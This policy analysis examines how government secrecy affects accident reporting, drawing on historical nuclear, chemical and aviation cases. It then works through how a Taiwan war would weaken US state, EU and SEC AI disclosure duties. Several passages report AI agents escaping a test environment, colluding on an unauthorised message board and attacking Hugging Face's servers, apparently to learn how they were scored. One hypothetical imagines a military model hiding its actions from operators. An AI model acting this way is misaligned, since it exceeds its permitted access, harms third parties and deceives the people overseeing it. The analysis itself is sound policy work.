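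Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal. The second reason is somewhat persuasive for a new programme, because officials and companies may speak more frankly if revisions don't start public arguments. That could justify a few weeks of privacy in August, but the government was still withholding the whole document three months later. It could publish a dated version and replace it when the rules change, as agencies routinely do.

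There is even less reason to hide the legal authority, which contains nothing a hacker could use. The government may believe that it needs no special statute to invite companies into a voluntary programme, and it may well be right. Saying so publicly would do it very little harm and would make it easier to tell when officials had gone beyond an invitation.

MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) describes a letter in which Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand suggested a practical way to separate public from classified material. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked the administration to reply within 30 days with an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to models, adding a classified annex if necessary. They also want Congress to put the review into a public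 statute so that companies and their customers know the rules.

The present secrecy is hardest on organisations outside the programme. A bank that isn't a trusted partner doesn't know how to apply or whether its competitors have already used a new model to find flaws in their own systems. Protect Democracy's complaint says that developers of open-source software appear to have no way to join. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also warns of favouritism, citing the administration's past treatment of AI companies. Protect Democracy has produced no evidence that officials chose any trusted partner improperly, but it would need the selection criteria and the partners' names to find out.

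The review's secrecy also makes it harder for safety researchers to decide what to test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. According to the complaint, these researchers can't know whether the federal review tests for the same failure. They might spend months repeating the government's work, or skip a test because they wrongly assume the government runs it.

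## What happened to accident reporting in industries placed under secrecy?

Secrecy rules have kept American accidents and dangerous experiments from the public for between a few weeks and several decades. In four cases whose documents later came out, the public learned late every time, and in two of them someone had admitted in writing that avoiding embarrassment was part of the purpose. It is much harder to show that secrecy made other operators miss a safety lesson, partly because people inside the same organisation could often still read the reports. The main counter-example is the US Navy's reactor programme, which is secret and appears to have been very safe. But the Navy ran all of its reactors itself and gave its inspectors real power, and no one in frontier AI is in that position.

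### The 1947 memo on human experiments

In the mid-1940s, doctors working for the American atomic bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it, so that they could set safe limits for workers who handled it in the bomb plants. The injections were experiments rather than accidents, but the officials who hid them left an unusually clear account of their reasons for doing so.

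In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients. He thought it revealed nothing the existing rules protected. Two months later a declassification officer at the new Atomic Energy Commission rejected the idea, warning that the experimenters and the government could face a "devastating lawsuit". *The AEC's Reaction* describes the exchange as part of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' inquiry, which President Clinton ordered in 1994.

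On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood instructed the commission's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to withhold any document that mentioned human experiments if it could have an "adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. He told staff to classify such papers as secret and asked them to raise three reports to that level. His memo, reproduced in full in *U.S. AEC document* (Valtin, 2012), mentions no danger from a foreign power.

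In September 1947 the commission's acting medical adviser wanted to classify documents on known public health hazards and reports on the medical aspects of criticality accidents, in which nuclear material starts an uncontrolled chain reaction. Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. In one review, the insurance branch worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

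The commission's scientists still had the information. A 1950 report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. Haywood's memo remained classified until February 1994. Two years later, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people whom its doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

In 1951 President Truman limited classification to matters of national security, and the current order goes further by banning the use of classification to prevent embarrassment. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* found that, despite Truman's limit, officials reportedly still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to hide details of the plutonium injections. It also found that officials imposed secrecy informally, telling researchers that information was unclassified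 but that they should keep it from the press. However, it found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government classified the existence of human radiation research.

In a passage quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee concluded that the secrecy, and the dishonesty that followed it, had probably done more damage than the radiation itself. This conclusion depends on counting lost trust as damage.

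### Bayer's "sensitive security information"

About sixty years later, a private company used a security law for much the same purpose. On the night of 28 August 2008, a tank of pesticide residue overheated and burst at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion fatally injured two operators, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* (2009). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Bresland said operators had bypassed critical interlocks, which automatically block unsafe steps, and that management knew.

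The plant also stored methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, and neighbours had wanted it removed for years.

The board planned to discuss the accident at a public meeting on 19 March 2009. Bayer objected that this could expose "sensitive security information" under the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which Congress had passed after the September 11 attacks to protect ports and shipping. The company could argue that the law applied because the plant had a barge dock on a river, and it had stamped about 2,000 pages with the security label. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* describes the claim as weak, but the board cancelled the meeting while it worked out what it could lawfully say.

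The board could still read those pages. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2009), a specialist blog that reviewed the company's testimony, some managers had considered using the label to withhold documents about methyl isocyanate from the board entirely.

William Buckner, Bayer CropScience's chief executive, gave that testimony at a hearing on 21 April, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009). Buckner conceded in writing that one motive had been "a desire to limit negative publicity generally about the company". He added that the company had hoped to avoid public pressure to reduce its stocks of methyl isocyanate or stop making it. Companies rarely admit such motives, and he probably would not have done so if the committee hadn't already obtained internal documents.

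The security claim soon failed. The Coast Guard, which administers the maritime law, announced in April that it would clear the information for release, and the board held its meeting on 23 April, five weeks late. The SEJ's *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem-Secrecy Ruse* (2009) reports that West Virginia's Senator Jay Rockefeller then proposed to ban such claims. That October, Congress amended the maritime law to forbid using the label to conceal a violation or prevent embarrassment.

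Bayer announced in August 2009 that it would cut its stocks of methyl isocyanate by 80%, and it stopped making the chemical in 2011. Public pressure, which the company had correctly expected, was presumably not the only reason.

Bayer's silence on the night of the explosion was more dangerous than the cancelled meeting, and it required no security law. Committee staff concluded that the company had withheld critical information from local, county and state emergency responders. Buckner gave a different account, but according to Chemical Facility Security News, transcripts from the emergency call centre supported the local witnesses.

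### An air crash and the state secrets privilege

It is harder to tell why the Air Force withheld its report on a B-29 bomber that caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, on 6 October 1948, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the report.

The Air Force refused to hand over the report, at first under its own regulations and later on grounds of military secrecy. It offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report in private. When it refused, he treated the Air Force as negligent and awarded the widows $225,000.

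The Supreme Court reversed the judgment without reading the report. In *United States v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Vinson (1953) set out the test that courts still use for the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances alone show this danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The plaintiff's need for the evidence affects how closely the judge should examine the claim, but no amount of need can override the privilege when real military secrets are at stake.

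The widows settled for $170,000. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, found online that the government had declassified its old air accident files. She ordered the report on the crash.

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families thought the accident report showed mistakes by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew that had nothing to do with the secret equipment. They went back to court and accused the Air Force of deceiving the judges. Fisher, who studied the case for *Political Science Quarterly*, adds that anyone could have learned about the secret equipment from a newspaper the day after the crash.

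The Department of Justice described the report differently in *Herring v. United States*, its brief opposing the families' appeal to the Supreme Court. The report described the mission as an electronics project that needed an aircraft able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. It also discussed the changes the Air Force had ordered to fix the B-29's engine trouble, information an enemy might have found useful. Judge Aldisert (2005) rejected the families' claim in *Herring v. United States*. He held that the original claim of privilege could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the bomber as well as its secret equipment, so the families could not prove perjury.

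That ruling clears the officials of fraud, which is hard to prove, but it doesn't show that the whole report had to stay secret. By 1948 the Soviet Union was already building a copy of the B-29, modeled on American bombers that had landed on its territory during the war, so it is doubtful that the aircraft's general workings were still secret. The few sentences about the mission were more sensitive, but the Air Force could have removed them, and a judge who had read the report could have told it to do so.

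Only the government can claim or waive the state secrets privilege. If a frontier model injured someone and the victim sued, the developer could not claim the privilege, but the government could intervene to claim it if the model had been doing military work.

### Uranium on the floor in Erwin

Secrecy can hide an accident even when nobody intends it to. Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, processes highly enriched uranium into fuel for the Navy's reactors. On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked from a transfer line into a glovebox, a sealed work cabinet, and spilled onto the floor. CBS News reported that a supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

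Uranium solution is most dangerous when it collects in a deep, compact pool. Fewer neutrons escape than from a thin puddle, so more of them split uranium atoms, which can start a chain reaction that releases an intense burst of radiation. The spill was near an elevator pit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant, later concluded that a chain reaction had been possible in the pit and in the glovebox, and would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause serious illness or death.

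The public heard nothing for 13 months. Representatives Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield reconstructed the reason in a letter to the NRC's chairman (Barton, 2007). In March 2004, the office that runs the Navy's reactors complained that documents on the NRC's website, when combined, could help someone attack the plant. In response, NRC staff began that August to mark all correspondence about the plant's naval work "Official Use Only" and removed 1,740 older documents from the public archive. The label is not a classification, and officials could apply it without finding that a particular document would harm national security. The policy was itself marked "Official Use Only", so outsiders didn't know it existed.

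The company, the NRC and the naval office knew about the spill, but local emergency and public health officials did not, according to Facing South's *Secrecy poses threat to public safety* (2007). The Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill* says the plant closed for seven months.

In February 2007 the NRC changed the plant's licence to require safety improvements. The law gave affected members of the public 20 days to ask for a hearing, but the NRC put the notice of this right inside the secret order. Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant* reports that nobody asked for a hearing.

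The spill became public because the NRC must send Congress a yearly list of serious events. The commissioners took a special vote to name the plant in the April 2007 list, and Physics Today gives most of the credit to one of them, Gregory Jaczko. The Associated Press found the entry in May. The commission published documents on the spill in July, and in September it dropped the blanket policy and made inspection reports and event reports public again. By then the policy had covered about 1,900 documents and 45 licence amendments at two plants, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007).

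Barton and Whitfield accepted that some of the documents were sensitive and asked the NRC to keep those secret. The 2004 policy made concealment the default, and any exception required a vote by the commissioners. The policy came 19 months before the spill, and there is no evidence that anyone wrote it to hide accidents.

The Erwin case is probably the closest precedent for what could happen to AI incident reports in a war. An agency could apply a similar label to everything it receives about frontier models without classifying any of it. The label alone would not be grounds for denying a FOIA request, but people rarely request documents they don't know exist.

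### Did other operators miss the lesson?

The Air Force could use the B-29 report even though the widows couldn't. It had defended its secrecy partly by arguing that witnesses would admit mistakes more freely if their statements stayed inside the service. This is a serious argument, and in 1984 the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for confidential statements to Air Force crash investigators. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories also used the plutonium data in their safety rules while the public knew nothing about it. In both cases, secrecy mainly kept information from victims and critics.

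The effect of secrecy at Erwin is less clear. The policy covered the only two companies the NRC had licensed to manufacture and store highly enriched uranium, and both made naval fuel, according to The Vindicator's *Nuclear fuel problems hidden under security*. The NRC could have warned the second company, BWX Technologies in Virginia, directly, but it could not as easily have told university laboratories or foreign fuel plants, some of which also handle uranium solutions.

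Those outsiders could have used the warning, just as American regulators had benefited from Japan's openness about an accident a few years before the Erwin spill. In September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and started a chain reaction that killed two of them. Japan published an account of the accident, and the NRC studied it for lessons that applied to American plants.

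If Bayer's claim had succeeded, other chemical companies would have lost useful safety information. Bypassing interlocks is dangerous in any plant that has them, and a manager elsewhere would learn more from the board's detailed account than from a statement that an unspecified safety system had failed. The claim failed, and it delayed the information by only five weeks.

Investigators did not trace a later accident to a hidden report in any of the four cases. Such a link would be very hard to prove, because it requires showing that the second operator would have read the report and acted on it. It is plausible that secrecy leads to repeated accidents, but these cases don't establish it.

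The risk should be greater in AI, because several competing companies build similar systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the published report let rival laboratories check their own test environments for the same weaknesses. If the government had classified that report, officials would have had to choose which rivals to warn, and only staff with clearances could have read the details. A company with no government contracts might not have been warned at all.

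### Why did naval reactors do better?

The Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. Civilian regulators do not license these reactors, whose designs are secret. The programme claims more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

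Much of this is the programme's own account, and outsiders can't check all of it. But a large release would be hard to conceal, because American warships visit foreign ports, and some host governments, including Japan's, monitor the water and air around them. If a reactor contaminated a harbour, the Navy might lose access to it.

The programme's organisation probably explains a good deal. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded it and ran it until 1982, put one office in charge of the reactors, from design and crew training to disposal. Its director now normally serves for eight years, much longer than most admirals stay in a post, and so has to deal with the results of their own earlier decisions. The office's representatives at shipyards report to headquarters rather than to the shipyards' managers. Examiners regularly test each crew and can find it unfit to operate its reactor.

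The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 cited the naval programme as an example for NASA, whose safety staff depended on the managers they were supposed to check. The board also noted that the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. The programme could teach them about that accident because a presidential commission had investigated it in public.

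In 2007 the Navy discovered that, despite strong oversight, sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. The Navy removed the captain and disciplined several of the crew, and the story was public within about a month. The sailors had the same temptation to hide their failings as Bayer's managers, but someone with authority was checking on them.

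The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without the power it needed to reach the surface. The core did not fail, so the Navy doesn't count this as a reactor accident. The Navy created a strict safety programme for submarine hulls and piping within months, and it changed reactor procedures so that crews could restore power faster. But it kept most of the inquiry's records secret for 57 years and began to release them only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued under FOIA.

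Having a single operator cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet navy was also a single operator and at least as secretive, but its reactor accidents killed sailors on the submarine *K-19* in 1961 and ten people during the refuelling of another submarine in 1985. The American programme also had a powerful technical office that could overrule commanders and was willing to hear bad news. Secrecy did not stop that office from doing its work, but there is little reason to think it made the reactors safer, except by protecting them from attack.

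The Erwin spill does not appear in the naval record either, although the plant was making the Navy's fuel and the naval office had prompted the secrecy policy. The office's concern for secrecy extended to the whole supply chain, but its close control of reactors at sea did not, because the NRC regulated the plant.

### How far these cases apply to AI

These are only five cases, and four of them are well known because the secrecy failed. Loether happened to search the internet, a commissioner pushed to name the Erwin plant, and Bayer's chief executive had to answer to Congress. Accidents that agencies hid successfully can't appear in this list. Cases in which officials protected a real secret and nobody suffered are also missing, because nobody investigates them. These cases therefore can't show how often secrecy leads to abuse, and they could make abuse seem more or less common than it is.

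The industries also differ from AI. The Navy can order every ship to change a procedure after one ship has an accident, but no American authority can currently order every frontier developer to change how it tests its models. Developers also compete for customers and investors, and an accident at one company may help its rivals. In that respect a frontier developer is more like Bayer than the Navy. It has a brand to protect and could be sued. It may also hold documents that really would help an attacker, which makes it easy to claim that releasing embarrassing documents would help one too.

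## What would a war over Taiwan do to each disclosure duty on AI developers?

A war over Taiwan would not automatically suspend any disclosure duty on AI developers. The three state AI laws have no wartime clause, and the EU's AI Act does not excuse a company because its home country is fighting. Most of the lost disclosure would result from exceptions already in these laws, government contracts, and companies releasing fewer models. The public would probably still get reports on commercial models, but with less information. Technical files for foreign regulators and detailed accounts of accidents could stop within days.

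Suppose China blockades Taiwan in April 2027 and fires on American ships that try to get through. The California, New York and Illinois laws would be in force by then, except for the Illinois framework and audit duties, which start in 2028.

### What changes on the first day?

Only Congress can declare war, but the president alone can declare a national emergency. The main emergency statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, would then let the president block dealings with foreign countries and their citizens, for example by cutting Chinese customers off from American models. But Congress has excluded "information or informational materials" from that power, so it would be a poor basis for stopping a company from publishing a system card.

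Other war powers are just as poorly suited to restricting what AI developers disclose. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a war or the threat of one can close facilities for wire communication. No president has used this power against the internet, and it would shut down a network rather than remove a paragraph from a report. The Espionage Act's wartime clause carries the death penalty, but it applies only to people who intend their information to reach the enemy. The statute that authorized mail and cable censorship in the Second World War covered only that war. The patent law's wartime clause would prolong secrecy orders, but these rarely affect anything in a safety report.

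Officials already have the most important powers in peacetime. Agencies can classify their own tests of a model and the work they pay for. The Commerce Department can restrict exports by letter, and any official can ask a company to keep quiet. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically, lets the president make companies put government orders first. In a war, officials would use these powers more often, and judges would probably defer to them more. Developers would also do more military work, and each classified contract would bring more of their results under government control.

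The government would need a new statute to forbid companies from discussing privately funded AI research, to abolish the state reporting duties, or to replace them with a compulsory federal reporting system. Congress might pass one quickly. It passed a broad war powers act 11 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

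### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact a published document when this is necessary to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must keep the original for five years, and the published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

Suppose a developer releases a model in June 2027 that is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs ports. Its system card could report the biology tests in full and explain that the company has withheld the hacking results because they could help China disrupt American supply lines. Readers would at least know that something was missing. If the results came from a classified test whose existence was also classified, the developer could omit the explanation too, and the card would look complete.

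No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, but two rules limit abuse. SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so it couldn't replace the redacted results with a claim that its model was harmless. The developer must also keep the unredacted original, so the state attorney general could examine the redactions after the war.

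A clause near the end of SB 53 could remove much more, because the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought a special version of a model and the contract forbade the company to disclose anything about it, California could not require a transparency report on that version or a report of an accident involving it. The word "strictly" should mean that a vague promise of discretion doesn't have the same effect, and a contract about one version shouldn't exempt the company's ordinary product. But the agency and the company write the contract, both may prefer secrecy, and they could agree on such terms in a week without asking Congress, a judge or California.

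All three state laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess how many people the armed forces might lawfully kill with its model. But if a frontier model steering an unmanned boat stopped following commands and injured a sailor, that would be a critical safety incident, because the loss-of-control category has no military exception. The developer would have to report it unless a contract or federal secrecy law prevented this.

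The public could lose information even if nobody used an exception. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, and in a war it might keep its best models for internal work. Giving the government a model for 30 days of testing would not count as deployment, but letting trusted partners use it on their own networks probably would, so a company that limited a model to those partners for the whole war would still have to publish a report.

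Every few months, companies send California a confidential summary of the risks from models they keep internal. The law firm Goodwin reads the right to redact as also covering these summaries. The statute's wording is narrower, since it allows redactions when a developer "publishes" documents, and these summaries go to the state in confidence. On the narrower reading, the state could demand the full summary, except for anything federal law forbids the company to send.

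War would make little difference to public access to incident reports, because California already exempts them from its records law. It could do more to limit the state's yearly summary of incidents, because the Office of Emergency Services must leave out anything that would compromise national security. Unlike a company, the office doesn't have to say that it left something out. There are so few large developers that even an anonymous description of an unusual incident might identify one of them, so a cautious office might publish little more than the number of incidents.

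### What if the federal reporting channel is classified?

California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Even a federal guidance document can qualify. In June 2027, for example, the federal government might tell developers to report incidents over a classified network, and California might accept this as a substitute.

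The company would tell California once that it intended to use the federal channel, and would then report only to the federal government. If it failed to report an incident, it would be breaking California law, but the state attorney general would have no obvious way to find out. The state office's yearly summary covers incidents that the office has "reviewed". If every report went to the federal government, the office would have none to review, and its summary could accurately list no incidents even if several had occurred that year.

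This outcome would require California's cooperation, because under the law the office "may" accept a federal rule but does not have to. The federal rule would replace only the incident reporting duty. Developers would still have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports and send the state their summaries of internal risk. Anyone could still report an incident directly to the state, but a person who learned of it through classified work could not lawfully include the details.

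New York's rule makes a classified channel much harder to use. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company that reports through a federal system must send the state a copy at the same time. If the report were classified, the company could not lawfully send it to state officials who lack clearances. It would have to skip the federal option and write New York a separate report without the secret details. That should often be possible, since the state requires little detail.

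Illinois sets stricter conditions than California and New York for accepting a federal regime in place of its own law, but a regime that met them could replace more of that law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state "shall" designate a qualifying federal regime, and a company can then satisfy the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal standards. In California and New York, a federal regime can substitute only for incident reporting. Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits with substantially equivalent requirements. Because Illinois's own audit rules require the company to publish a redacted report, a completely secret federal audit should not qualify.

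New York and Illinois lack California's exception for federal contracts. A company would still have to withhold classified details, because federal law overrides state law when the company cannot obey both. An ordinary confidentiality clause covering unclassified facts would be a much weaker excuse for not reporting.

If the war lasted into 2028, the Illinois audit law would require the company to give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, but the company could not lawfully show classified files to an auditor without a clearance. The auditor's report must describe the nature of the information reviewed, so the public might at least learn that the auditor had not reviewed the company's military work.

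### Could Washington simply order the states to stop?

A dispute over telephone records suggests that the president would have trouble doing this alone. In 2006, after newspapers reported that phone companies had given customers' call records to the NSA, officials in Connecticut, Maine, Missouri, New Jersey and Vermont tried to make the companies explain what they had done. The federal government sued all five states, arguing that the inquiries interfered with national security. In July 2007 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to rule that federal law barred the inquiries outright.

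In 2008, Congress passed a surveillance law that took away the states' authority to investigate or punish companies for allegedly helping intelligence agencies, and the judge ended the states' inquiries the following year. Congress could pass a similar law for AI developers. Until it did, the Justice Department could sue over particular disclosures, and it would have a much stronger case on a classified incident than on a safety framework.

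### An American company that may not answer Brussels

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover a version of a model built only for the Pentagon, but it would still apply to the version sold in Europe, even if American soldiers used the same model.

Article 78 makes European officials keep what they receive confidential and protect national security interests. This limits what they can reveal, but it does not let a company refuse to give them information. Suppose that in May 2027 the Commerce Department tells developers they need a licence to send technical information about their best models to any foreign authority. Two weeks later, the AI Office asks one of these developers for its current technical documentation.

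The company would first apply for a licence. The US government might well grant it, since European governments would probably be allies or at least friendly. If the material was classified, the two sides could use a 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's secrets. But a licence usually takes weeks, and companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have only two to five days to report the most urgent incidents.

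If Washington refused, the AI Office might still be able to read the pre-war technical documentation, because a developer based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there who keeps a copy for regulators. An American order could not easily bring back a copy already in Europe, but that copy would become less useful with each update to the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that fails to hand over documents up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. The AI Act doesn't list a foreign government's order as a defence, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. In a 1987 case where the positions were reversed, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over documents did not stop American courts from ordering companies to produce them.

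The Commission would probably hold off on using its full powers, because European businesses rely on American models and a heavy fine in the middle of a war would anger Washington. But the AI Office would still not have the documents. If the developer kept refusing to provide them, the office would have to decide whether Europeans should keep using a model whose latest risks it could not examine.

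### What investors would hear, and when

A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This could fill a gap in the state laws, because a company might well have to tell its shareholders that spies had copied a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

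The SEC rule lets a company delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the US attorney general determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can add another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, a further 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can allow more time.

AT&T used the delay in 2024. It learned in April that hackers claimed to have copied records of its customers' calls and texts. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company told the public on 12 July that the theft affected nearly all its mobile customers.

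That delay ended on a known date, which makes it a better model for wartime secrecy than most of the laws above. But an older SEC rule bars companies from putting classified information in their filings, so if the government classified the details of a theft, investors might never see them. Privately held developers don't have to file these reports. Banking groups have asked the SEC to repeal the 2023 rule, partly because they think early disclosure helps attackers.

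### What may a whistleblower say about classified work?

SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers to state or federal authorities, with no exception for classified information. But California cannot authorise anyone to receive information classified by the federal government. An employee who gave classified defence information to a state lawyer without a clearance could go to prison under the Espionage Act, even if they had good reasons.

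Suppose an engineer with a clearance finds that the military version of a model has been hiding its actions from its operators. She can report it to the Defense Department's inspector general, or to Congress through the procedures for classified complaints. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report dangers to either, with separate rules for people who work for intelligence agencies. California's law might also protect her, because an inspector general is a "federal authority".

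She could tell the state attorney general about unclassified matters, such as the company's decision to stop testing its commercial model for deception, but not that she was worried because of something she had seen in the military version. Her complaint might therefore be true but unconvincing.

The whistleblower could find it harder to keep her job than to find somebody to tell. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not second-guess the denial of a security clearance, and courts have generally taken the same approach. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance as retaliation, but she would mostly have to pursue that complaint inside the government. SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for an independent reason. If she had lost a clearance that her job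 required, the company might be able to prove this.

Illinois's whistleblower rules closely resemble California's but also let employees go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's bill text. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general labour law still protects people who report serious dangers to public safety.

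### The Hugging Face attack, replayed in wartime

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

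The reports contained far more than any state form requires. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

No state AI law required those reports, and it isn't clear that the attack was a critical safety incident. Nobody was hurt, so it would count only under the category for models that deceive their developers. The message board is some evidence of deception, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it's debatable whether a hacking test fits that description. Even if the attack counted, California's copy of the report would be confidential.

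Now suppose that the same events happen on the same dates in July 2027, three months into the war.

In this scenario, OpenAI is running the test for the NSA under a contract that classifies the agents' behaviour and the test logs. Hugging Face has not signed any such contract, so it can still announce on 16 July that somebody has broken into its servers. OpenAI tells the NSA on 20 July what happened but cannot tell Hugging Face without permission. SB 53 would not apply where it strictly conflicted with the contract. If the attack was reportable, New York and Illinois might get a short notice without the classified details, provided the government had not also classified the fact that OpenAI was involved. METR and Redwood could not study the logs or publish their findings without clearances and permission.

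Meanwhile, in a war with China, people would probably suspect China of the attack. Officials who knew the truth would have to either correct the mistake without revealing the test or let the public blame China for an American accident. The secret might not last, because Hugging Face could trace the attack from its own records and publish what it found.

In this case, OpenAI runs the test for itself and sends a report marked as protected infrastructure information to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The protection binds only officials, so OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood could all publish as they did in 2026. But OpenAI could also say that it had reported to the government and needn't discuss the matter further.

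**After an informal request.** An official asks Hugging Face on 15 July to say nothing, and later asks OpenAI and the outside researchers to stay silent too. If Hugging Face agrees, the public hears nothing on 16 July. But the request wouldn't remove any legal duty. If the attackers had taken Europeans' personal data, for example, Hugging Face might still have to tell a European regulator within 72 hours. Every organisation would also have to agree to stay silent, and any of them could speak publicly without committing a crime.

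The days in the table run from 16 July.

| Version | After 1 day | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened in 2026 | The public knows about the attack. OpenAI has not yet traced it to its agents. | OpenAI knows the probable cause. No full report is public. | Anyone can read the reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood. |
| Classified contract | The public knows about the attack but not the cause. | The NSA and OpenAI's cleared staff know the cause. Hugging Face knows only what its own records show. | The public still has no official cause. Rival developers without clearances have not seen the lessons. |
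| Protected infrastructure information | The public knows about the attack but not the cause. | CISA has OpenAI's report and may have sent out an anonymous warning. | The public has the full reports if OpenAI still wants to publish. A FOIA request for its submission fails. |
| Informal request | Hugging Face and some officials know about the attack. | OpenAI and those officials know the cause. State offices have a confidential report if the incident qualifies. | The public knows whatever has leaked, or whatever a company that refused has published. |

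The classified contract harms transparency the most because it binds the people who best understand the accident. The informal request could keep the attack itself secret for longer, but it is the easiest arrangement to break.

### Which duties would last longest?

This ranking runs from the duty most likely to survive to the least likely, assuming the war lasts at least several months and Congress passes no new secrecy law.

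1. **Ownership filings in New York and Illinois.** Large developers must name their significant owners and give contact details, and the states publish lists of the companies that have filed. These documents contain almost nothing of military value.

2. **Published safety frameworks.** They describe procedures in general terms, and the existing versions are already public. A developer could loosen its framework for the war, but it would have to do so in public.

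3. **Transparency reports on commercial models.** Customers need most of the basic facts anyway. The summaries of hacking and weapons tests would shrink, and models built only for the military would probably disappear from the reports.

4. **Incident reports to the states.** They are short and confidential, so a company can often leave out the secret parts. They are safest in New York, which insists on copies of federal reports, and weakest in California because of its contract exception.

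5. **Disclosure of cyber incidents to investors.** The attorney general can delay it for months, but the delay has a limit. It ranks below the state reports because classification can keep the details out of a filing permanently, and because private companies are exempt.

6. **Summaries of risk from internal use.** These cover the models most likely to be doing secret work. A state office would also find it hard to notice if a summary left one out.

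7. **The Illinois audit.** It doesn't begin until 2028, and an auditor without a clearance could not examine classified work. Its report on the commercial side of the company could still be useful.

8. **The states' yearly incident summaries.** Officials would probably keep producing them, but could lawfully remove nearly everything of interest.

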